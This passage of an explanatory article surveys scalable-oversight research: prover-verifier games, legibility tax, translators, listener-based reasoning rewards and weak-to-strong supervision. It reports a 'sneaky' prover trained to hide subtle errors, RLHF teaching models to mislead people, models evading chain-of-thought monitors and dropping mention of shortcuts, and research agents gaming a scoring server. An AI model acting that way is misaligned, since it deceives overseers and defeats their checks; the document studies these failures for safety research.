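The prover's reward combines the verifier's score with whether the solution fits the assigned role. The researchers have the prover write several solutions to the same problem in the same role, and subtract the average score from each one:

relative score = verifier's score − average score for the group

The reward then depends on whether the relative score is positive:

reward = c × r × relative score, if the relative score is above 0

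reward = −1, otherwise

Here c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. The following example uses invented scores, averaging 0.5, for four solutions to one problem.

| Illustrative solution | Verifier's score | Relative score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
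| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row gets a lower reward than the wrong but fairly convincing one in the second. To do well, a prover therefore has to write correct solutions that the verifier also rates as correct.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove that the game leads to the intended result under ideal conditions. They assume that the verifier commits to a strategy first and that the prover, which can be any function, then responds as well as it can. An equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, exists exactly when completeness and soundness are achievable. But the proof requires that a solution that fits its role always earn more than one that doesn't, which isn't true in the second and third rows of the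 table. Real models also can't compute every possible function, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The researchers also tried a reward that follows the rule, giving the prover the verifier's score if the solution fitted the role and a fixed penalty if it did not. Training went worse, probably because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. A verifier can then learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style without learning to find mistakes. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. With the stricter reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

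### Whether people found the solutions easier to check

Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those the prover had written before training, and many more of them were correct. Rewarding only correct answers, by contrast, made the solutions harder to check.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one first-round solution, it had to find how many minutes of a three-hour total were left for a third exam after exams of 45 and 90 minutes. It added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later round, it calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Every step followed from the one before except that it gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counted four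 gallons instead of three.

GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions fit this pattern. The worst passage in each solution stayed clearly flawed while the average passage improved, so the mistakes were confined to a smaller part of the text. Human accuracy on sneaky solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds.

The result for people is weaker evidence than the one for helpful solutions, because it comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call "potentially flawed". Only ten contractors took part. They had at most one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell, although practice should have made them better at judging the later solutions.

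#### The verifier as a stand-in for people

The main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, but training the prover to satisfy it kept the prover's solutions readable for people. This result surprised Kirchner and colleagues. It suggests that a small verifier can stand in for human readers when a developer wants to know whether a change in training makes solutions easier or harder to check.

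The experiment doesn't show that the verifier makes the same mistakes as people, because it only compares averages from different rounds of training. Both averages could move in the same direction even if the verifier and the contractors misjudged different solutions. Checking this would require both to judge the same solutions.

The contractors were also unusual as weak checkers, because the 45-second limit made the task hard. Most adults can check school mathematics if they have a few minutes. The experiment therefore shows that the solutions became quicker to check. Clearer writing may not be enough to help someone check a proof that is beyond them.

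All the results come from one set of fairly easy problems whose solutions tend to follow a standard form. The method also needs the right answer to every training problem, because the researchers have to tell the verifier which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legibly on subjects where the answers aren't known, but they did not test this.

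### How weak the verifier can be

The researchers also varied the capability gap, which they measured by training compute.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved and the verifier became harder to fool |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

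One problem asked for the age of a man who is five times as old as his daughter, who is three times as old as a three-year-old. The right answer is 45. With the smallest verifier, the prover's solution began with a long series of promises to introduce useful concepts and notations. It then calculated sums of money and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too limited to check a solution, and that the prover then learns to get high scores from it by some means other than good mathematics. They explain the failure at equal size by saying that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that small models are much more likely to accept a wrong answer if it is their own. A developer who chose the most capable verifier available might therefore get worse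 results than with a smaller one.

The mixture of old and new examples was tuned only for the verifier at 1/1,000, so better settings might have made training work for the smallest and largest verifiers. The human judgments of the equal-size prover's solutions also come from the pilot.

Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new provers solely to deceive each verifier, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Two of the three could still fool a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until the fourth round.

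A developer can't use these ratios to work out which verifier would best represent people. The ratios compare models from one family, and there is no obvious way to express a person's ability as a fraction of a model's training compute.

### The legibility tax

A legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when its developer trains it to be easy to check instead of only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%. The tax was therefore about 20 percentage points.

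Several features of the experiment may have made the tax larger than necessary. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, even though notes that help to solve a problem may not help a reader. One model also played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the two shared parameters. Finally, the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but clearer. They knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

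#### A separate translator

Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and its training then stops. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it gets the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as in the original game. Kim and Lee also redefine completeness to require that the verifier accept correct solutions, but not that the solver always be correct.

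The solver and translator were both Llama 2 7B, and the verifier was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3 |

The translator eliminated almost all of the tax, which was 34.7 points in Kim and Lee's version of the original game. But the comparison is unfavourable to the original game because, as they acknowledge, their prover could not reason before writing its proof. This may be another main reason for its low accuracy.

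The translator's 56.9% accuracy also doesn't measure whether its solutions are legible. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be close to the solver's, and a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%. The evidence for legibility is weak. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test any human readers.

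A translator can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In those cases, the training reward penalises a translation more the further its score is above average, but with four translations per problem, this penalty never exceeds about 1.7 points. A below-average score gets a flat penalty of 2 points. The reward therefore gives the translator no incentive to make the solver's mistake easy to see, and the reader depends on the verifier to catch it.

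#### Reasoning that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* introduces REMUL, a method that rewards a model for reasoning that other models can continue. The model in training, called the speaker, solves a problem. The researchers cut off its reasoning trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and give each partial trace to three other models, called the listeners, which continue the reasoning to their own answers.

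reward = number of listener answers that match the speaker's answer

With three listeners and three cuts, the highest possible reward is 9. This is close to rewarding transfer utility, but a match counts even when the speaker is wrong, and the listeners are not weaker than the speaker. All the models have about 14 billion parameters.

Rewarding the speaker only for agreement made it less accurate. When the researchers added a reward for correct answers, the two rewards interfered with each other and the speaker still did worse than before training. REMUL therefore trains for correctness separately, by fine-tuning the speaker on correct answers without directly training it on what to write in the trace.

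The table shows averages over four sets of reasoning problems for Qwen3-14B. For the third column, the researchers suggest an answer in the question and, when this changes the model's answer, check whether the model mentions the suggestion. The legibility ratings come from a model, not from people.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mentions the hint (%) | Legibility rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 93.2 |
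| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 91.1 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 94.1 |

REMUL raised accuracy over the original model by 1.8 points for Qwen3 and by 1.5 points for a second speaker, Phi-4. But both models were still less accurate than when trained only for correctness. This loss, the tax, was 1.0 point for Qwen3 and about 1.6 for Phi-4. Three of the four problem sets have 250 questions or fewer, so differences this small could be due to chance. On the fourth, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, the tax was 2.6 points for Qwen3 and 1.7 for Phi-4.

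The trained speaker doesn't seem to have earned this reward by announcing its answer at the start of the trace, which it could have done without explaining anything. When the researchers cut its traces short and made it answer immediately, it generally needed more of the trace to answer correctly than the original model did. Its traces also contained fewer changes of direction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", and were slightly shorter on three of the four problem sets.

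Using listeners from different model families helped. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker, accuracy was about the same on the two sets of problems tested, but the speaker mentioned hints less often. Copies may follow a trace because they would have made the same leaps in reasoning, much as a verifier of equal size shares the prover's blind spots.

No weaker model or person read the traces in REMUL's experiments, so the results don't show that either would find them easier to follow. The paper describes an approach by West and colleagues (2025) that does involve a weaker model. While the strong model is being trained, a weak model that is no longer being trained occasionally writes part of the text. This is meant to keep the result intelligible to weaker models.

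### When training rewards what the checker sees

Checking a model's answers against known ones limits how much it can gain by merely looking good. In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover earns a positive reward only if its answer is right, so it gains nothing by hiding a mistake. Kirchner and colleagues also tried removing this protection. They assigned no roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They ended each round once the prover had learned to satisfy the verifier with solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time.

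Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions from one round to the next. This result also comes from the flawed pilot. If it holds up, developers can't assume that a more reliable verifier means the model's text is becoming clearer to people.

Training a model on human approval instead of known answers is also risky. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that this training can make people more likely to misjudge the model's answers.

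A developer can also lose information by penalising a model for writing in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut, even if it still takes it.

Google's safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), says the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using their output as a training signal, so that the monitors stay useful. Mowshowitz writes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade such monitors when it has a reason to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

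In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI reports that it unintentionally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear sign that this had made their reasoning harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough grading pressure would make monitoring less reliable, and it has kept its policy of not grading reasoning.

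In the original prover-verifier game, the solution that the verifier scores is also the prover's reasoning, so training for legibility can also change that reasoning. A verifier that found expressions of doubt unconvincing might teach the prover to leave them out, even when the doubt was justified. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the reasoning directly could make a model more likely to hide its intentions, and they suggest a translator partly for this reason.

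A developer who uses a translator can leave the solver's reasoning unchanged for a monitor to read and give people the translation. But the translation only has to justify the answer, not describe how the solver found it. If the solver took a shortcut, a reader of the translation might never know, so someone still has to read the original reasoning.

REMUL trains the trace by rewarding agreement among listeners rather than any particular statement, and the speaker became more open about hints without being rewarded for mentioning them. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for mentioning hints. Qwen3 then mentioned them 78.4% of the time, more than with any other training, but its accuracy fell to about 46%. It also relied less on its written reasoning on all four sets of problems, both in tests that cut the trace short and in tests that planted mistakes in it.

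## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In the prover-verifier game, the researchers knew the right answer to every training problem, but people who supervise a superhuman model often won't know the answers. The strong model may then have only a weaker supervisor's labels to learn from, including the wrong ones.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels usually ends up better than the weak model, though one might expect it to copy the labels and do no better. Most later research on the subject builds on their experiment.

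### The experiment and its score

1. The researchers split a labelled dataset in half and fine-tune a small model on the true labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half. On a yes-or-no question, its label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is yes.
3. The researchers fine-tune a much stronger model, the strong student, on these weak labels. It never sees the true ones.
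4. They fine-tune another copy of the strong model on the true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

They then test all three models on new questions and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 66% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (66 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.30. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as the ceiling model would score 1.

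A high PGR doesn't guarantee a good student, because the ceiling may be low. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap is small. With a gap of 20 points, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR, but with a gap of 4 points it adds 0.25.

Burns and colleagues think that students outperform their supervisors because they already understand the task from pretraining, their initial training on huge amounts of text, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Goel and colleagues suggest that complementary knowledge explains the improvement. If the student and supervisor know different things, a student with 60% accuracy might reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%.

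### Supervising GPT-4 with a much smaller model

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest, which they describe as "GPT-2-level".

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics, science and common sense | Above 0.20 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.50 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
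| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.40 when the gap was small | A chain of intermediate models |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred | About 0.10, almost never above 0.20 | Extra training on the text of the replies: 0.10 to 0.20 higher |

Weak supervision recovered the least on the last task, predicting people's preferences. This is the most worrying result because companies train chatbots with reward models that make these predictions. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques. They don't know why weak supervision worked so much better on the language tasks.

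For the chess puzzles, the smallest model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. The chain had two intermediate models before the largest. This helped most when the final student was large. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

For reward modelling, the student first learned to predict the text of both good and bad replies, without being told which ones people preferred. This may have leaked some information, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies. Stopping the training at the best moment would have raised the PGR further, to between 0.30 and 0.40, but finding that moment requires true labels.

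In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even though the supervision made it worse. PGR doesn't capture this because its formula omits the student's performance before fine-tuning.

#### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards the weak label even when the student has good reason to disagree. The confidence loss lets the student's own opinion count as well, by training it towards a mixture of the two:

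target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its current probability converted to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor assigns a statement a 0.70 probability of being true and the student assigns it 0.20, which becomes a verdict of 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Ordinary fine-tuning would have pulled the student towards 0.70, while the new target keeps it close to its original 0.20.

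Burns and colleagues start α at 0 and increase it over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They set the cutoff between 0 and 1 so that half of the verdicts in each batch are 1, because half of the true labels are 1. A supervisor would need to know or estimate that proportion to set the cutoff this way, and the method is practical only when there are few possible answers.

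The confidence loss relies on the student being right when it disagrees with its supervisor. That is more likely when the student is far more capable than the supervisor, which may be why the loss helped most when the capability gap was wide and did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students.

#### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. On four others, all the models were almost perfect.

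Few of the variants EleutherAI tried helped. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. In another, the researchers used a simple classifier to find and remove the 10% of weak labels that least fitted the student's internal representation of the data. Neither consistently improved results. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was so small that it could have been due to chance. Burns and colleagues also saw little effect when the gap between the weak and strong models was about this size.

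EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It also notes that results varied so much between datasets that a supervisor would need some trustworthy labels to check whether the strong model had learned the right thing.

### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) that it had given the problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, nearly the same model that EleutherAI had used, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

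| Dataset | What the student judges | Additional test on less familiar material |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | Comparisons from two other collections |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from the AIME competition |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Harder programming problems |

To give the agents something to beat, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat dataset:

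- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about
- drawing answers out of the strong model without using the supervisor
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

The agents worked in separate environments but shared their findings and code. They had no access to the true labels, so they sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

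Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached nearly three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Scores for legitimate methods were probably inflated too, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever did best on the test. One of the agents' simplest methods scored 0.68 by training on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. That is a surprisingly large improvement over methods the researchers had already tuned, two of which used the same techniques.

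#### Estimating when the weak label is wrong

One of the discovered methods, which scored 0.78, treats the weak supervisor as a noisy channel that sometimes corrupts the true label, and estimates what that label was.

1. The untrained strong model says which of two replies, A or B, is better. It answers several times, with different wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. The average gives an initial estimate of the chance that A is better.
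2. For each pair, the method records how confident the supervisor was, how strongly the strong model leaned one way, how much its opinion changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed.
3. The method uses these facts to estimate how often the supervisor errs on pairs of that kind. It has no true labels to count errors with, so it looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most likely.
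4. Bayes' rule combines the initial estimate with the weak label. The less reliable the supervisor seems to be on that kind of pair, the less its label counts.
5. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and the labels, and the cycle runs a second time.

When the supervisor has picked A, the calculation in the fourth step is

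new label = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the initial estimate of the chance that A is better, h is the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f is the chance that it picks A when B is better.

| Illustrative supervisor, which has picked A | p | h | f | New label: chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable on such pairs | 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Poor on such pairs | 30% | 60% | 40% | 39% |
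| No better than a coin toss | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Labels from a reliable supervisor override the strong model's predictions, those from a poor one only lower its confidence, and those from a useless one have no effect. But the method starts from the strong model's own predictions when it estimates how reliable the supervisor is. If the strong model is confidently wrong about some kind of pair, the method will tend to attribute the disagreement to supervisor error.

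#### Keeping the labels that fit the strong model's view

Another method discards half of the weak labels and leaves the rest unchanged. It scored 0.75, and Wen and colleagues count it among the agents' stranger ideas.

1. The untrained strong model processes every training example, and the method saves its internal activations. These are lists of numbers that place similar examples close together.
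2. Each example gets a score for how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict its weak label from the activations. It gets another for how many of its nearest neighbours have the same weak label.
3. It also scores higher if it lies in a crowded region and if the supervisor was fairly but not extremely confident, at around 89%. Extreme confidence may mean that the supervisor took a shortcut.
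4. The method adds up the scores, keeps the best half with equal numbers of each label, and trains the student on those.

The method will tend to discard an isolated mistake, because it will usually differ from the labels around it. It will keep a mistake that the supervisor makes on every example of some kind, because the labels around it will match. EleutherAI's filters used much the same idea and didn't help, but they removed only about a tenth of the labels in most cases, and the models and data were different.

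#### Other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues developed all these methods on the chat data, then tried two of the best on mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It depended heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much worse on code.

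Wen and colleagues also tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production infrastructure and a dataset about the helpfulness of chat replies. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Sonnet's base model had only weak preferences between the replies, so it had little basis for correcting the labels. They suspect that they drew out its preferences badly, because they only asked it to choose A or B and didn't let it reason first.

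Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that scored 0.78 on the chat data. They report no test of the 0.97 method on a large model. The agents showed that one pair of small models had a lot of unused ability, at least on one dataset. This counts against EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training already brings out nearly all of a model's ability.

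### Learning when to trust the weak teacher

Both of the agents' methods above use the strong model to find bad labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the weak model's activations. A model's activations can contain signs that its answer is wrong even when the answer sounds confident.

Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the weak model's activations at the end of an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Training it requires questions with known answers, but these can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on MMLU and used it on five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The student then learns only from the answers with the highest trust scores. The weak Qwen model was right on about 53% of the general-knowledge questions, but 98% of the labels that the trust function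 selected were right.

All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers, except those in the last two columns. "Random weak labels" means an equal number of weak labels chosen without the trust function. Recovery is Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own measure, and PGR is Burns and colleagues' formula applied to the published scores.

| Task and student | Weak teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels | Recovery | PGR |
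|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 101% | 1.00 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 93% | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 110% | 1.13 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 76% | 0.50 |

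Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the results as "near-lossless", which fits the first four rows but not the last. Recovery starts from the untrained student instead of the weak teacher:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on true labels − untrained student)

Whether recovery or PGR is the better measure depends on how well the student does before training. Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on general knowledge before any training, which would already count as a PGR of 0.78. Recovery is better there because it counts only what the training added. On chess, the untrained students solved nothing, so recovery also counts the progress the OLMo student made in reaching its teacher's level, and the student's PGR of 0.50 is more informative.

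The trust function made the biggest difference for OLMo on general knowledge, where random weak labels barely helped. For Qwen3-14B, random weak labels closed most of the gap without it.

#### Beating the true labels

The student trained on a weak model's chess moves learned more than the student trained on correct moves, but the two trained on different puzzles. The trust function selected mostly easier puzzles for the first student, while the second got a random selection of the same size.

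To separate the effect of puzzle choice from that of label errors, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles the trust function had selected and replaced the weak teacher's moves with the correct ones, which changed only 4.7% of the labels. Qwen3-14B then scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels and well above the 39.9% it scored with randomly chosen puzzles. The choice of puzzles was therefore the main reason for the advantage. Choosing easy puzzles doesn't fully explain the advantage, because Qwen3-14B scored only 35.9% with a random sample that had the same mix of difficulty. According to a chess engine, many of the "wrong" moves that the trust function accepted were also better than the official answers.

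Each trained student then became the teacher for the next larger one. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% at the end of this chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Burns and colleagues had also found that a chain helped on chess.

The trust function worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so a supervisor would need known answers to similar tasks. Using this method with human supervisors faces a more basic obstacle, because nobody can read a person's activations to see whether a label is trustworthy.

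### Using the weak model as a critic

A weak model that can't label an answer reliably may still be able to point out that the answer ignores one of the question's conditions. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* describes a way to train the strong model on such comments.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model comments on each answer. It doesn't have to give the right answer itself.
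3. The strong model revises each answer in light of the comment.
4. The researchers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
5. They train the strong model to write, without seeing the comment, as it would have written with it. At each word, training moves the model's probabilities towards those it has when the comment is in view.

The updated model then writes new answers, which receive new comments.

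With Phi-4-mini as the critic, the larger Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. With Qwen3-1.7B as the critic, Qwen3-4B improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% on graduate-level science questions. The IFEval gain lasted until the end of training, but the science score had fallen to 39.3% by then, about one point above where it started. The science test had just 121 questions, so even the peak score could be partly due to chance.

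The fourth step requires the correct answers, so the method can't yet be used on tasks that nobody can check. A fair comparison would be to train the strong model directly on the same answers, to see whether the critic adds anything.

The researchers also tested criticism without training. They gave the strong model 16 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

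| Tasks solved in 16 attempts (%) | IFEval | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| Weak critic, then revision | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| A harmful comment where available, then revision | 88.0 | 83.3 |

The last row uses the same comment for all the attempts, chosen because it had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This eliminated the gain on the science questions, so the content of the criticism mattered there. On IFEval most of the gain remained, and much of it may have come from the chance to revise, which the model without a critic didn't have.

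*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the weak model write part of the strong model's reasoning. During training, two copies of a small model take turns adding to a reasoning trace. One copy stays fixed and gives the final answer, and the other earns a reward when that answer is right. A stronger model then replaces the fixed copy, with no further training. On 96 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best accuracy of a large model called Inkling rose from 78.1% to 81.6%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, from 96.9% to 96.1%, but it fell to 93.0% with an untrained partner. Most weak models would probably need this kind of training before their contributions did more good than harm.

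### Whether the experiments apply to human supervisors

In all these experiments, the weak model stands in for a person and the strong model for a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues point out two ways the analogy could fail, either of which would make the results look too good.

#### The student may already know the task

GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included simple science questions like those in the experiment, along with people's answers, so the model only had to recognise the task. A superhuman model may have abilities that no human text demonstrates, perhaps acquired through reinforcement learning, and these might be harder for a weak supervisor to bring out.

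Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to train much better vision models that had previously learned only from unlabelled images. These models still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that, at least in image recognition, a student can surpass a weaker teacher without having seen the task before, though sorting pictures into categories is very different from judging a research plan.

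Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how pretraining affects a strong model's ability to outperform the weak model that labels its training data. They trained 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from successive points in pretraining, on labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. The task was to predict which replies people would find more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions did worse than the weak model. Later versions did better than it, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

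Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential, but their design makes that conclusion hard to avoid. They trained only the student's final linear layer, so anything the student knew about the replies had to come from pretraining. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a good general understanding of language from that of familiarity with the task, and only familiarity with the task would be a problem for the analogy.

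#### People may make different mistakes

A small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger student model to imitate, which would help the student avoid learning them. Human mistakes could be easier to imitate, because future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A student could then learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give, even when it could produce a better one. In experiments that compare people and models, their errors also overlap only partly.

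The most direct reply is to run the experiment with people. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used both small models and hurried people as supervisors. The supervisors wrote example answers for the student to imitate, then compared pairs of answers.

When small models supervised larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions, the larger models again did better than the examples they had learned from. Training them further on the small models' preferences between answers, using a common method called direct preference optimization, brought little or no improvement. Because these preferences were unreliable, the larger model had to stay close to where it started to avoid learning its supervisor's mistakes, but this also kept it from unlearning the mistakes it already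 had.

Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to repair the examples instead:

1. They split the examples in half and train a copy of the student on each half.
2. Each copy writes new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen.
3. The supervisor compares each new answer with the original and keeps the better one. At most 15% of the examples change in a round.
4. A fresh student trains on the improved examples.

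This method, iterative label refinement, did better than direct preference optimization in all four settings with small models as supervisors.

For the human version, online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. Workers had up to a minute for each comparison between a human answer and one from the student model, Llama 3 70B. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method. In each round, people chose the model's answer over the human one with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time.

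Label refinement again gave the better results, but the overall pattern looked most like the simulations with unreliable examples and reliable comparisons. The small models were therefore reasonable stand-ins for hurried people when writing answers, but the people compared answers more reliably than the small models did. A researcher who had tested only small models would still have picked the right method, but would have underestimated how reliably people compare answers.

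The study covers one kind of task, and GPT-4o rather than a person judged the final answers. Like the contractors in the prover-verifier experiment, the workers also lacked time rather than ability. Burns and colleagues suggest testing less able supervisors by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

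## Which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits

Strong students often outperform their weak supervisors, so they must not learn all of the supervisors' mistakes. A student may be unable to represent a mistake, or its training may end before it learns the mistake. Neither limit is guaranteed to stop the student from learning mistakes, and both can also stop it from learning things the supervisor got right.

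### The misfit identity

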